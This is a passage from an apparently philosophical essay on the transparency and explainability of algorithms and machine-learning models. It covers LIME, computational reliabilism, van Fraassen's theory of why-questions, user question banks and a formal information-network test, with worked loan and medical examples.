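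Creel regards this as partial algorithm-level transparency, because it shows doctors the part of the algorithm that mattered for this decision. But she admits that the medical model never builds a simple sum of symptoms, so it is unclear whether LIME's list is knowledge of the model at all.

A description of how a system behaves can be true even if the system doesn't compute its behaviour that way. A cook who knows that water's boiling point falls by about one degree for every 300 metres of altitude knows something true about water, although nothing in the pan computes a linear formula. Likewise, LIME's list may support the claim that the model would have given flu a lower probability if the patient had reported no headache. Anyone who can submit inputs to the model can test this claim.

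However, this is knowledge of how the model behaves near one case. Creel defines algorithm-level transparency as knowing *which* algorithm a program carries out, and two programs with very different algorithms could make the same predictions for patients like this one and so receive the same list. LIME fits only the looser form of her account, which requires knowing the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. "Faithful" is similarly ambiguous. Ribeiro and colleagues call an explanation locally faithful if it matches the model's behaviour near the case, which is a weaker requirement than correctly reporting what produced the output.

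Behavioural knowledge is still useful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it correctly classified 94 per cent of the posts held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. This reliance was not visible in the accuracy figure, but LIME's results were enough to show that the classifier would do badly elsewhere, even to someone who did not know its internal steps.

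"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, also describes two ways the method can fail. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, no list of important patches will explain the label. And if the model's behaviour near the case is far from linear, there may be no faithful simple sum. The signature-checking network illustrates the second problem. It flags a form only when exactly one of the two signatures is missing. If we fit a weighted sum to the four possible forms and count them equally, both signatures get a weight of zero, even though removing either one changes the verdict. If we start from a form with both signatures and count the forms nearer to it more heavily, both weights become negative. The sum then correctly predicts the verdict when one signature is missing, but not when both are.

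LIME's list, like the simple pendulum formula, needs a warning about where it holds. Ribeiro and colleagues note that one can estimate how well the sum fits the sampled predictions and show this to the user. They also say that the method is fairly robust to sampling noise. But *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found that LIME's explanations involve sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook, including the random sampling around the input. A doctor who sees one list cannot tell whether another sample would have produced a different one. Repeating the procedure would reveal this, but a list that comes out the same every time may still fit the model badly.

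Lipton worries more generally that people may end up optimising post-hoc explanations to be plausible. He compares this to admissions decisions that institutions attribute to virtues such as leadership, when the real reason is often racial or gender discrimination. He says that anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation should state its purpose and give evidence that it serves that purpose.

### Dumbbells with arms

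Feature visualisation produces pictures instead of lists. To find out what an image-recognition network had learned about objects such as dumbbells, researchers at Google started from random noise and repeatedly altered the image to increase the network's response to the label "dumbbell". The pictures showed dumbbells, but also parts of the arms lifting them. The researchers suggested that the network might never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm. Creel says that researchers typically deal with such a problem by retraining the network, perhaps with added pictures of dumbbells on their own, because it is hard to tell which group of neurons to change.

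Creel classifies this as run-level transparency, on the grounds that it revealed a feature of the training data. This makes some sense if the run is the training, since the training pictures were its input. But the visualisation shows which images the network responds to most strongly after training, and the claim about the training pictures is a guess at the cause, which someone would have to confirm by looking through them. The method shows more directly that arms raise the score for "dumbbell", which partly answers a question about the learned rule. Creel also says that visualisation supports a high-level understanding of which features the algorithm uses, so by her own account it seems to belong at least partly at the algorithm level.

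That answer is limited because the images are unlike ordinary photographs, and a picture that produces a very strong response does not show how much an arm matters in a typical photograph. The images also do not settle whether the arms are a mistake. Creel points out that people make dumbbells for lifting, so one could regard a lifting arm as part of the concept. The Google researchers treated the arm as an error because they already had a view of what a dumbbell is.

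### Matching questions to forms of transparency

Answering "Where is the bug?" can require any of the three forms, since the fault may lie in the equations, the code, the hardware or the data. The table is meant for cases where the person asking has already narrowed the question down.

| Question | Form of transparency | What would help answer it |
|---|---|---|
| What rule does the system apply? | Algorithm-level | A statement of the rule, with tests on many different inputs if a computer learned it |
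| Which symptoms most affected this patient's prediction? | Algorithm-level, in the loose sense and only near this case | A LIME list, with a measure of how well it fits |
| The equations are right, so where in the program is the bug? | Code-level | A map of the program's parts, and a comparison of intermediate results with an independent program |
| What happened in this case? | Run-level | The exact inputs, the version of the program, and logs of the run and any hardware faults |
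| Why did the same program give a different result today? | Run-level | Records of both runs, including the data and any random numbers |
| Did the training pictures teach the network to expect an arm? | Run-level, for the training run | The training pictures themselves, with feature visualisation as a clue |

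## Whether reliability can replace knowledge of how a system works

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed, in 1971, how it works. They had good reason to trust it anyway, because it had helped many patients. The strongest case against demanding knowability from computer programs rests on the same reasoning. If a program gives correct results nearly every time, people may be justified in believing them without knowing its algorithm, its code or what happened during the run.

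### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek start from process reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from a bad machine may have been luck. Computational reliabilism applies this theory to simulations. If a researcher believes a result because a reliable simulation produced it, her belief is justified even though she could never check the calculation by hand.

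On Goldman's theory, she does not also need any reason to think that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek find this too lenient, because it cannot explain why scientists bother to test their simulations. They require her to have such reasons, and accept four sources of them:

- *Verification and validation.* Besides verifying the program, researchers validate it, which means comparing its results with measurements of the real world.
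- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers build several different models, look for a result that they all give, and try to identify the shared structure that produces it.
- *A history of successes and failures.* Programmers keep the techniques that have worked and drop the ones that have not.
- *Expert knowledge.* Experts choose the assumptions and judge whether a result falls within the range they would expect.

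Each source of reliability needs support of its own. For example, a simulation that starts from a random arrangement is only as reliable as its random-number generator. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of support ends. They also offer no way to measure how much each source contributes, but they rank verification and validation above expert knowledge, which can be idiosyncratic.

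Durán and Formanek make an exception for climate science, where data are too scarce for much validation and expert judgement counts for more. This is awkward for their theory because they consider expert judgement a weak source, yet anyone deciding whether to believe HadCM3's sea level prediction for 2100 has to rely on it, since nobody can yet compare the prediction with the real level.

Durán and Formanek illustrate robustness analysis with two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy, which Marco Ajelli and colleagues compared. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other divided the population into areas around airports and assumed that people within an area mix fairly evenly. Both put the epidemic's peak at nearly the same time, although the second predicted infections in 5 to 10 per cent more of the population. Durán and Formanek conclude that researchers may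 believe the timing. But the simulations shared their starting conditions, and an error there could have shifted both peaks together, just as CLASS and CAMB could share a mistake in their common module.

### Accuracy without reliability

Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning. He sorts the indicators of reliability into three types: the system's technical performance, its connection to established scientific concepts and expertise, and the debate through which a community accepts or rejects its outputs. A system is reliable only if it *would* also give correct outputs over an appropriate range of cases, which a good record alone does not guarantee.

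Durán illustrates the difference with a neural network that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, some 1,120 of them of people with no convictions. The network achieved an AUC of 0.954. Durán takes this to mean that it classified about 95 per cent of faces correctly, but it actually means that, given one random photograph from each group, the network would rate the convicted or wanted person as more likely to be a criminal about 95 per cent of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, roughly what guessing would achieve. They took this as evidence that the original result was not due to overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data.

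Durán still calls the network unreliable. Whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network has no connection to any theory of crime. He also thinks transparency would not have helped, because justifying an output by pointing to the functions that computed it would be circular.

This seems right about justifying an output, but looking inside a system may still be a good way to discover that its outputs are false. If someone found that the network was responding to a slight smile, which happened to be more common in one set of photographs, they would have an excellent reason to distrust it, and their reasoning would not be circular. Durán concedes in a footnote that a defender of post-hoc explanations could argue along these lines.

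### Explanation and errors

Creel agrees that a record of success matters, but thinks scientists are right to want more, partly because they want explanations. On some leading accounts, scientists explain a phenomenon by identifying the parts of a mechanism and how they interact, and nobody can do this from a system's inputs and outputs alone. A reliabilist can accept this, because an engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall may only need to believe the 0.44 metres, even if a climate scientist also wants to know what caused it.

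Her other reason, that access makes errors easier to detect, is harder for a reliabilist to dismiss, because people can establish that a system is reliable only if they notice when it fails. Creel points out that scientists often have no other way to check a result. Her example is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator where software keeps only about 100 of the 600 million collisions detected each second. Physicists considered using deep learning for some of this work, and some of them called the prospect a nightmare. If the software wrongly discards a collision that would have revealed a new particle, the data are lost and the error is never recorded. Physicists can test the software on simulated collisions, but only on the kinds they have thought of.

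### When conditions change

An accurate record of past performance can also mislead when conditions change. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket failed about 37 seconds after launch. Its navigation software included a module that had worked properly on Ariane 4. The module stored a number representing the rocket's horizontal velocity in a format that cannot hold anything above 32,767, and on Ariane 5 the number was too large. Nobody could have predicted the failure from past flights alone, but an engineer who knew the module's limit and the new rocket's trajectory could have.

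A further difficulty with machine learning is that the limit may not be written down anywhere. Durán discusses a study by Rich Caruana and colleagues, in which a model for pneumonia patients rated those with asthma as *lower* risk. The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals treated asthma patients more intensively, so fewer of them died.

In an invented example, a hospital tests such a model on past patients, and it labels 800 of them low risk, including 100 with asthma. Sixteen of the 800 died, including two with asthma, so the model was right for 98 per cent of them if "low risk" counts as a prediction of survival. The hospital then starts sending low-risk patients home. The next 800 are like the first, except that the 100 with asthma no longer get intensive care, and 15 of those 100 die.

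| | Deaths in the test | Deaths after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients with asthma | 2 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Other low-risk patients | 14 of 700 | 14 of 700 |
| All low-risk patients | 16 of 800 | 29 of 800 |
| Correct predictions of survival | 98.0% | 96.4% |

A larger test on the same hospital's records would not have prevented this, because those asthma patients had received intensive care too. Monitoring the model's overall accuracy might not reveal it either, since accuracy falls by less than two percentage points while deaths among asthma patients rise more than sevenfold. But a doctor who learned that asthma lowers the score would ask why. The project team found the real problem in roughly this way. Caruana and colleagues report that a model made of readable rules, trained on the same data, included a rule that asthma lowers risk. The team then decided against using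 a more accurate neural network, because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see.

Durán treats the case as evidence against the model's reliability, because doctors expect a prediction to assume the same care for everyone. That verdict is sensible, but nobody could have reached it without first finding out that the model was using asthma. A doctor with only black-box access could have found this out by submitting the same patient with and without asthma, but would have had to think of that test. Readable rules also expose patterns nobody thought to test for.

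There is some experimental evidence that this kind of access helps. Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier at first, but only three did after seeing which parts of the images it had used. The number who mentioned snow as a possible factor rose from 12 to 25. The study was small and the flaw was unusually easy to see, so it does not show that explanations would reveal subtler flaws.

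### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys, whose definition of opacity started much of this debate, raised another objection in a 2020 talk. Suppose a face recognition system has an excellent record and then wrongly identifies an innocent person as having been at the scene of a crime. One error hardly changes its success rate, but Humphreys thinks an error this bad can make us stop regarding the system as reliable.

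Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies that people should first find out what kind of error it was. If they run the system again under similar conditions and the error disappears, it may have been bad luck. If the error recurs, one of the indicators they relied on was probably inadequate, incorrect or missing. For example, a face recognition system designed for uncovered faces may fail when people wear masks. Durán says its users should then suspend their trust until the old conditions return or someone adapts the system, but need not abandon it.

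Rerunning the system is a weak test for many learned models. A network with fixed parameters and no random steps will give the same answer to the same photograph every time, unless a fault such as a flipped bit interferes, so nearly all of its mistakes will count as systematic. The advice about masks is good, but it depends on knowing which changes matter. It is easy to guess that a mask will cause trouble for a system that measures mouths, but much harder to guess that snow will cause trouble for one meant to recognise wolves.

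Durán's example of a missing indicator is NarxCare, an American program that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs. It wrongly flagged a woman, Kathryn, because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. He suggests that the relevant community should scrutinise critical outputs like this, for instance by having doctors check the patient's history. Such a check would probably have cleared her, but only because the doctors would have found out what had raised her score. Reliabilism therefore relies on knowledge of how an output arose in the cases where it most needs support.

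Durán is more convincing when he says that Humphreys's standard may require more than any theory of knowledge can provide. Every method people use to identify suspects will sometimes pick the wrong person. A single terrible error is a reason to investigate the system, but whether to stop using it also depends on how often the alternatives make the same kind of error.

### What scientists can learn from an opaque model

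Scientists want models to help them understand the world, as well as to give outputs they can believe. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that a model can help them understand the world even if they don't understand the model itself. In her view, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about, which she calls *link uncertainty*, is usually what limits understanding, rather than the model's opacity.

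Sullivan compares two opaque neural networks. One classifies photographs of skin lesions as cancerous or benign, and the other guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Dermatologists have long known that a lesion's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so the first network can add to existing knowledge. No comparable evidence links faces to sexual orientation, and the second network may be responding to grooming or pose. Wu and Zhang's network fails Sullivan's test for the same reason that it fails Durán's.

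However, evidence that lesions are linked to cancer doesn't show that a particular network is looking at the lesion. Julia Winkler and colleagues found in 2019 that a commercially available network gave harmless moles higher melanoma scores when the photographs showed ink markings, which surgeons draw on the skin around suspicious lesions. Scientists have to know at least roughly which features a model uses to know which link needs evidence. Opacity can therefore cause link uncertainty, even if Sullivan is right that the two are different.

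In *Two Dimensions of Opacity and the Deep Learning Predicament*, Florian Boge develops this idea by distinguishing opacity about *how* a network learns and computes from opacity about *what* it has learned. HadCM3 is mostly opaque in the first way, since its builders chose the variables and know which of them stand for temperature or salinity. A deep network can be opaque in both ways, because its internal quantities may not stand for any concept that scientists have. In *Computer-Based Methods of Knowledge Generation in Science*, which includes joint work with Boge, Grünke concludes that opacity does not in principle prevent learning from simulations, but that opacity about the model itself could be a fundamental problem for machine learning.

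Grünke illustrates the difference with two chess programs. When he wrote about it in 2019, Stockfish searched through millions of positions and scored them with rules people had written, such as how much a rook is worth. No player could follow the whole search, but anyone could look up what the scores were based on. AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself, so nobody could look up what its evaluations were based on.

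Boge worries that scientists could discover something with a network long before they can explain it, because explaining it would require concepts they had yet to invent. The problem is most serious in exploratory work, where researchers use a network to search data for patterns they haven't specified in advance. Sullivan's example of a skin cancer network is an easier case, because people supplied the categories.

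Eamon Duede is more optimistic. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, he argues that opacity matters much less when scientists use a network to suggest a hypothesis than when they use it to justify one. In one of his examples, mathematicians trained a network to predict an algebraic property of knots from their geometry. Its predictions were better than chance, which suggested that the two were related, so the mathematicians looked at which geometric measurements mattered most and formulated a conjecture. Their first version was false, but they revised it and proved the result. The proof does not depend on the network, so nobody needs to understand or trust the network to accept the theorem.

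Drug discovery can work the same way. In 2020, researchers used a system called BenevolentAI to search biomedical data for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19, and it identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Other doctors then warned that the drug could leave some patients more vulnerable to other viruses, and Durán treats this debate as part of what makes the system reliable. On Duede's distinction, the system only supplied the idea, and evidence about patients was needed to show whether the drug was safe and effective.

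Suggesting and justifying are sometimes hard to separate. If a network ranks ten thousand compounds and a laboratory can test only fifty, the ranking determines which compounds never get a test. Testing will probably expose a bad suggestion, but a good compound that the network ranked too low may never be discovered. The collider's software poses the same problem in a more extreme form.

### The charge of a double standard

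People make important decisions too, and nobody can inspect how their brains do it. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, John Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics of opaque algorithms often hold machines to a higher standard than people. When a judge or a loan officer explains a decision, we expect reasons, such as the applicant's large debts, not an account of neurons. Even these reasons can be unreliable, because people are often unaware of what influenced them and sincerely give false explanations. Zerilli and colleagues think algorithms should generally have to give the same kind of reasons, not a technical account of their inner workings.

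Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reply in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* that a double standard is sometimes justified, and discuss the implications for automated driving. Driving seems a plausible case for one. If a self-driving car hits a cyclist, "it mistook her for a parked car" is the kind of reason a human driver might give. But the manufacturer also needs to know what in the software caused the mistake, because every other car with that software may make it too, whereas a human driver's poor eyesight affects only the car they are driving. People also have much more experience of how tired, drunk or prejudiced humans go wrong than of how neural networks do.

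These differences are a reason to ask for more information where an error could be repeated at scale or take an unfamiliar form, but not to reject every opaque system in favour of a person. If a network detects more cancers than the doctors it would replace, with no more false alarms, patients may be better off with it even if nobody can explain how it works, provided the comparison covers patients like them.

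It is also easier in one respect to ask more of machines than of people. A bank can submit the same application to its credit model twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and compare the results. It cannot do this with a loan officer, who would remember the first application and might guess the purpose of the second.

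## What makes a question about a system relevant

A loan officer might explain a refusal by pointing to the applicant's debts, but the applicant's income, the lender's chosen pass mark and the electricity supply to the lender's computer also contributed to the outcome. Whether the debts are the right fact to mention depends on what the applicant wanted to know. If transparency means being able to learn the answers to relevant questions, someone has to specify which questions are relevant and what each one requires.

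### The three parts of a why-question

In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, van Fraassen (1980) defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and treats the question as a triple:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

P is the *topic*, the statement the person wants explained. X is the *contrast class*, a set of alternatives that includes the topic. R is the *relevance relation*, which determines what kind of fact can count as a reason. An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Someone who gives this answer claims that P and A are true, that the other members of X are false, and that A bears the relation R to P and X.

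Suppose a small lender uses this formula, with monthly income and repayments in euros, and approves anyone who scores at least 60:

score = 20 + 0.02 × income − 0.03 × repayments + 2 × years in current job

An applicant earns 2,400 euros, repays 700 and has been in her job for one year. She scores 49, and the lender refuses her a loan. Her neighbour has the same income and repayments but has been in his job for nine years, so he scores 65 and gets his loan.

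She might ask why the lender refused her rather than approving her. All three inputs are relevant to this question, because a change in any of them could have added the 11 points she lacked. She needed about 367 euros less in repayments, 550 euros more income, or five and a half more years in the job.

She might instead ask why the lender refused her rather than her neighbour. They both lost 21 points for their repayments, so the relevant fact is now the eight-year difference in their employment, which is worth 16 points. To learn this, she needs a fact from her neighbour's file, which the lender may have no right to show her. If she asks why the lender refused her this month when it approved an identical application last month, the answer may be that it has since raised the pass mark from 45, which has nothing to do with either file.

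*The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* (2022) denies that contrasts are this fundamental and argues that a plain "Why P?" and its contrastive version can and should have equivalent readings. Even if that is correct, a lender asked only "Why?" still has to find out whether the question involves a comparison with the neighbour.

The relevance relation can also vary while the topic and contrast stay the same. In van Fraassen's example, someone can explain why blood circulates by saying that the heart pumps it or that it brings oxygen to the tissues. Similarly, a lender can explain a decision by citing a factor in the calculation ("because you have only one year in your job") or the lender's purpose ("because we lose money on people who have just changed jobs").

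A relevant answer can still be a poor one. Van Fraassen discusses a university that admitted a lower proportion of women than men, although each department admitted them at about the same rate. Women had applied more often to departments with higher rejection rates. Once we know a woman's department, her sex doesn't help explain why she was rejected. In the lender's case, people from the applicant's postcode may be refused more often because they have larger repayments. Postcode would then predict refusals, but the three figures in the formula would be a better answer.

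### When anything can be an answer

Van Fraassen's definition of a question puts no restriction on the relevance relation R. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that this trivialises the theory, and the objection reappears in Salmon and Kitcher (1997), *Van Fraassen on Explanation*. Kitcher gives the construction in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*. For any two true statements A and B, we can form a why-question about B to which A is the only direct answer. The contrast class contains B and its denial, and R is defined to hold only between A and the pair of B and that contrast class. If A is "the lender's front door is green" and B is "the lender refused the applicant", then on van Fraassen's theory the colour of the door explains the refusal.

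Kitcher and Salmon also imagined someone asking why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day of that year, with astral influence as the relevance relation R. A true description of the planets' positions could then count as an answer. They thought the proper response was to reject the question.

Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that van Fraassen would reject it too. He wrote that a factor must be scientifically relevant before context can make it relevant to an explanation. Accepted science therefore restricts the relevance relation R first, and the asker's interests restrict it further. This is a fair reading of van Fraassen, but it means that interests alone cannot determine what is relevant.

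It also needs adjusting for systems that people build. If a lender included star signs in its formula, "because you are a Scorpio" could be a true and relevant answer to why the applicant scored 49. There is no astronomical reason to think that Scorpios repay less often, but that is an objection to the formula. R should include only factors that affected the outcome here, which excludes the green door, as well as star signs at any lender that does not use them.

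### Interests, tasks and rights

Many factors affect an outcome, and nobody needs to know them all. The interests of the person asking do not determine which ones are relevant. A loan applicant may be curious about the programmers' salaries, but the lender's system is no less transparent if she never finds out. Another applicant may have given up on banks and want to know nothing, but his lack of interest does not make the system transparent to him.

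Relevance could instead depend on what a person has to do. A clerk who enters dates of birth needs to know which format the program accepts, whether or not this interests him. However, whoever assigns the task then also decides what is relevant. If a lender defined the clerk's job as typing in figures and reading out decisions, questions about errors would be irrelevant. Some tasks also deserve no help, such as a fraudster's attempt to find out which false income the program will accept.

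A better approach to these cases treats a question as legitimate if someone in a given role needs the answer to exercise a right or meet a duty. An applicant who may contest a decision needs to know which data the lender used, and an auditor who must look for discrimination needs the decisions on many applicants. The fraudster has no right that requires an answer.

But rights are disputed. Lawyers disagree about whether the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to an explanation. If only legal rights counted, a government could make a system more transparent by abolishing the right to ask about it. So moral rights must also count, although people disagree about those even more.

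### Four questions and six roles

Zednik (2019) makes the most detailed attempt to derive questions from people's tasks, in *Solving the Black Box Problem*. He takes six roles from Tomsett and colleagues and illustrates them with a program that assesses loan risk. *Operators* enter the data and read the output. *Executors* decide on the loan. *Decision-subjects* are the applicants, and *data-subjects* are the earlier customers whose records trained the program. *Creators* build and maintain the program, and *examiners* audit it.

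Zednik matches these roles to four questions from the work of David Marr, a vision researcher who held that scientists should explain an information-processing system at three levels.

| Question | Marr's level | What answers it | Who mostly needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the system do? | Computational | The output for each combination of inputs | Operators |
| Why does it do that? | Computational | The features of the world to which the inputs and outputs correspond | Executors, examiners, decision-subjects and data-subjects |
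| How does it do it? | Algorithmic | The steps between input and output | Creators |
| Where does it do it? | Implementational | The physical parts that carry out the steps | Creators, and sometimes others |

Zednik's "why" is narrower than van Fraassen's. An operator can report that the risk value is 0.794, but an executor must know that this stands for a high risk of losing money. Zednik retells a story, probably apocryphal, of a neural network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. All the friendly tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and the enemy ones under cloud, and the network was responding to the weather. A list of inputs and outputs would not have revealed this, because the network's answers about those photographs were correct. Someone had to compare its behaviour with the world outside to discover why it gave those answers.

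Answering "how" questions requires looking inside the system. Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues, for example, studied networks that work out sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). A network could finish each bracket before using its result, in which case it would hold −1 after reading the 3. Or it could keep a running total, flipping signs where necessary, and would hold 6 at the same point. The researchers trained a second set of networks to read such values from the first set's internal activity, and the readings fitted the running total better. Zednik adds that it is unclear how anyone could use such readings to change what a network does.

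*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) suggests that Lipton's kinds of transparency are roughly a modern version of Marr's levels. Creel's kinds match the levels less closely, because Marr's lowest level covers which hardware carries out a step, whereas run-level transparency also covers what happened on one occasion, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit.

Zednik matches questions to roles too neatly in places. He says applicants are concerned with "why" and not "what", partly because their data belong to them but the program's data structures belong to the company. Yet an applicant who asks whether smaller repayments would have got her the loan is asking about outputs for different inputs, which is a "what" question by his definition. Ownership may give the company a reason to withhold details, but it does not show that she doesn't need them. Zednik does allow exceptions for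 "where" questions. People may want to know which country a company stores their data in, since that determines which laws protect it.

### A bank of users' questions

Philosophers can work out which questions a role should raise, but designers also want to know what users do ask. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, built a question bank for this purpose. They began with the explanation methods that already existed and worked backwards to the questions each could answer, with help from an earlier classification by Lim and Dey. This gave them six categories, and they added three for descriptive information:

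- *How* does the system make predictions overall?
- *Why* did it make this one?
- *Why not* a different one?
- *What if* the input changed?
- *How to be that*: what change would lead to a different prediction?
- *How to still be this*: how much could change without altering the prediction?
- *Input*: what data did the developers train it on?
- *Output*: what does it produce, and how can people use it?
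- *Performance*: how accurate is it, and what mistakes does it make?

For the neighbour with 65 points, the answer to "how to still be this" is that his income could fall by 250 euros before the lender would refuse him.

Liao and her co-authors then interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM. They asked each to list the questions that users had or might have, and only afterwards showed them cards with the categories. The nine categories covered 124 of the 170 questions collected. The researchers set aside 22 of the other 46 because those questions did not apply to AI products in general. From the remaining 24 they drew five new forms of question, including how the system changes over time, what a term means and what happened to other users.

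The list covered 73 per cent of the questions, which is respectable given that it started from the available techniques. But the questions came from designers at one company, who were reporting what users want, and Liao and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete.

The interviews also support van Fraassen's emphasis on contrast. Designers often ranked questions about particular predictions near the top, and said that users asked them after a surprising result. One designer had used LIME on a tool that predicted clothing sales. LIME could identify the boot cut as the reason a pair of jeans was predicted not to sell, but she wanted to know whether skinny jeans would have sold better. Existing methods handled "why not" questions poorly, partly because users rarely state the outcome they had expected.

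In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) turned the question bank into a procedure in which users' questions guide the choice of technique, the design and the evaluation. They tried it on a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

Language models fit the categories less well. Unlike a loan decision, which has one obvious alternative, a paragraph of generated text has countless alternatives, so "why this?" has no clear contrast class until the user supplies one. *Through the Looking-Glass* (Cortiñas-Lorenzo, Lindley and colleagues, 2024) examines workplace systems that search a company's documents and messages to find out, for instance, who knows about a topic. It notes that language models bring in new groups of people with their own needs for transparency. An employee may wonder which parts of her work the system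 shows to colleagues, and to whom. None of the nine categories quite covers her question, because she may never have used the system.

### How the decision arose and whether it was right

Many people who ask "why?" want a justification. Salmon (1978) thought this was perhaps true of most why-questions, and warned against confusing requests for justification with requests for scientific explanation. In his example, an employee got a larger raise than a colleague because she had been earning less than a man in the same job. That is a reason why the raise was fair, whether or not it was the manager's actual motive.

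The refused applicant can likewise learn exactly how she scored 49 without learning whether 60 is a reasonable pass mark. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported a more serious case, in which a healthcare program used patients' expected medical costs to decide who should get extra help. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same expected costs. Someone could have understood the cost calculation perfectly and still not known whether the program was helping the right people, because that depends on whether help should go to those in most need and on how well cost reflects need.

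This suggests a case for replacing transparency with *justifiability*, meaning that people can come to understand why a decision is correct. Learned models often rely on proxies, and a list of proxies may be little use to a doctor who disagrees with a recommendation. She may learn more from a second program that points out something she overlooked, such as a side effect this patient would find intolerable, even if the program that made the recommendation never considered it. A justification can be sound without matching the program's steps.

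But a sound justification can hide a mistake. Suppose the applicant had worked in her job for ten years, but a clerk typed "1". Her correct score is 67, so she should have got the loan. A separate program, used to justify the refusal, might output that 700 euros is a heavy burden on an income of 2,400. This is true and sounds reasonable, but it wouldn't reveal the typing error. To find that, she needs to know which figures the lender used.

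Justifications can also hide unequal treatment. If the lender used a pass mark of 60 for one ethnic group and 45 for another, it could still give a plausible reason for each refusal. An auditor could discover the different pass marks by comparing many decisions, without inspecting the program's internals. The auditor would then have learned something about how the lender decides that the stated reasons would not reveal, even taken together. People therefore often need to know both how a system decides and what justifies its decisions, and the evidence for one may not settle the other.

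### Questions people don't know to ask

In van Fraassen's theory, a why-question arises only if the background knowledge of those involved implies that its topic is true and the alternatives are false. An applicant who doesn't know a program scored her cannot ask why it gave her a 49. If the only relevant questions were those that arise for her, the lender could make its system more transparent by keeping it secret. Defining relevance by rights and duties avoids this result, because she needs the information to contest the decision whether or not she knows the system exists.

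She still has to find out that there is something to ask. She can start with a question that assumes very little, such as "What information about me did you use, and what did you use it for?" The answer may mention the score, which she can then ask about. Examples can also help. Liao and colleagues heard only three "what if" or "how to be that" questions from users, but once the designers saw these categories on a card, several thought of uses for them. People may rarely ask for an answer simply because they don't know they can have it.

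Organisations face the same problem before they release a system. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and colleagues describe impact assessments that use open-ended questions instead of checklists to try to uncover risks that nobody has listed. They acknowledge that these assessments are still prone to failures of imagination, and recommend discussion among people from different disciplines. Even a varied group can miss things, so a readable model, like the one for pneumonia patients, helps because people can come across a rule in it before they think to ask about it.

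## A formal test of whether a system can answer a question

If a recruiter and a hiring manager choose a shortlist in a meeting and nobody takes notes, a rejected candidate may have every right to know their reasons, but the reasons may be gone. Brännström and colleagues propose a formal test of whether a system or its records contain any information that would settle a question. This has to be established before van Fraassen's theory can help people pick the best of several true answers. They apply the test to a recruitment tool that a municipality was considering.

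### Sites, channels and refinement

The test starts from a diagram of sites and channels. A *site* is a place where information exists, such as a CV, a score or a list of candidates. A *channel* is a step that turns the information at one or more sites into information at others. In the municipality's process, one channel produces a recruiter's score from a CV and the job requirements. A person or a program can carry out the step, so one diagram can cover both a language model and a meeting.

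An information network consists of a set of sites, a set of channels and an ordering of the sites in which each channel's inputs come before its outputs. Information therefore cannot flow in a circle. If a company retrained its tool each year on the people it had hired, a modeller would have to draw each year as a separate part of the network.

Every diagram leaves things out, so Brännström and colleagues need a way to say that one network is a more detailed version of another. They call this *refinement*. The simplest diagram of the recruitment tool has one channel, shown here in brackets:

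template, candidates → [AI assessment] → ranked candidates with scores

The template lists the interview questions and how to score them. This diagram gives *what* the tool does. A modeller can refine it to show *how*:

template, candidates → [filter] → remaining candidates → [interview] → answers → [evaluation] → ranked candidates with scores

The modeller can expand each of these channels in turn, as far as their knowledge goes. Other refinement rules let them split a site into parts, show that a step uses only some of its inputs, add an output, or add a new source upstream of an existing input, but no rule lets them remove a site.

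*L(N)* is the set of all networks that refine *N*, including *N* itself. A real system is always more detailed than its diagram, so someone who accepts *N* as correct knows that the system is one of the networks in *L(N)*, but not which one.

### A question as a set of alternatives

The other half of the test comes from inquisitive semantics, a theory of meaning that covers questions as well as statements. *Inquisitive Semantics* (Ciardelli, Groenendijk and Roelofsen, 2013) explains it with a meeting that Peter and Maria may attend. There are four possibilities: both attend, only Peter does, only Maria does, or neither does. An *information state* represents what someone knows as the set of possibilities they have not ruled out.

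The theory identifies a question with the information that would settle it. "Will Peter attend?" has two *alternatives*:

- Peter attends: {both, only Peter}
- Peter does not attend: {only Maria, neither}

An information state settles the question if it lies entirely within one of these sets. Knowing that both will attend also settles it, although this is more information than the question requires.

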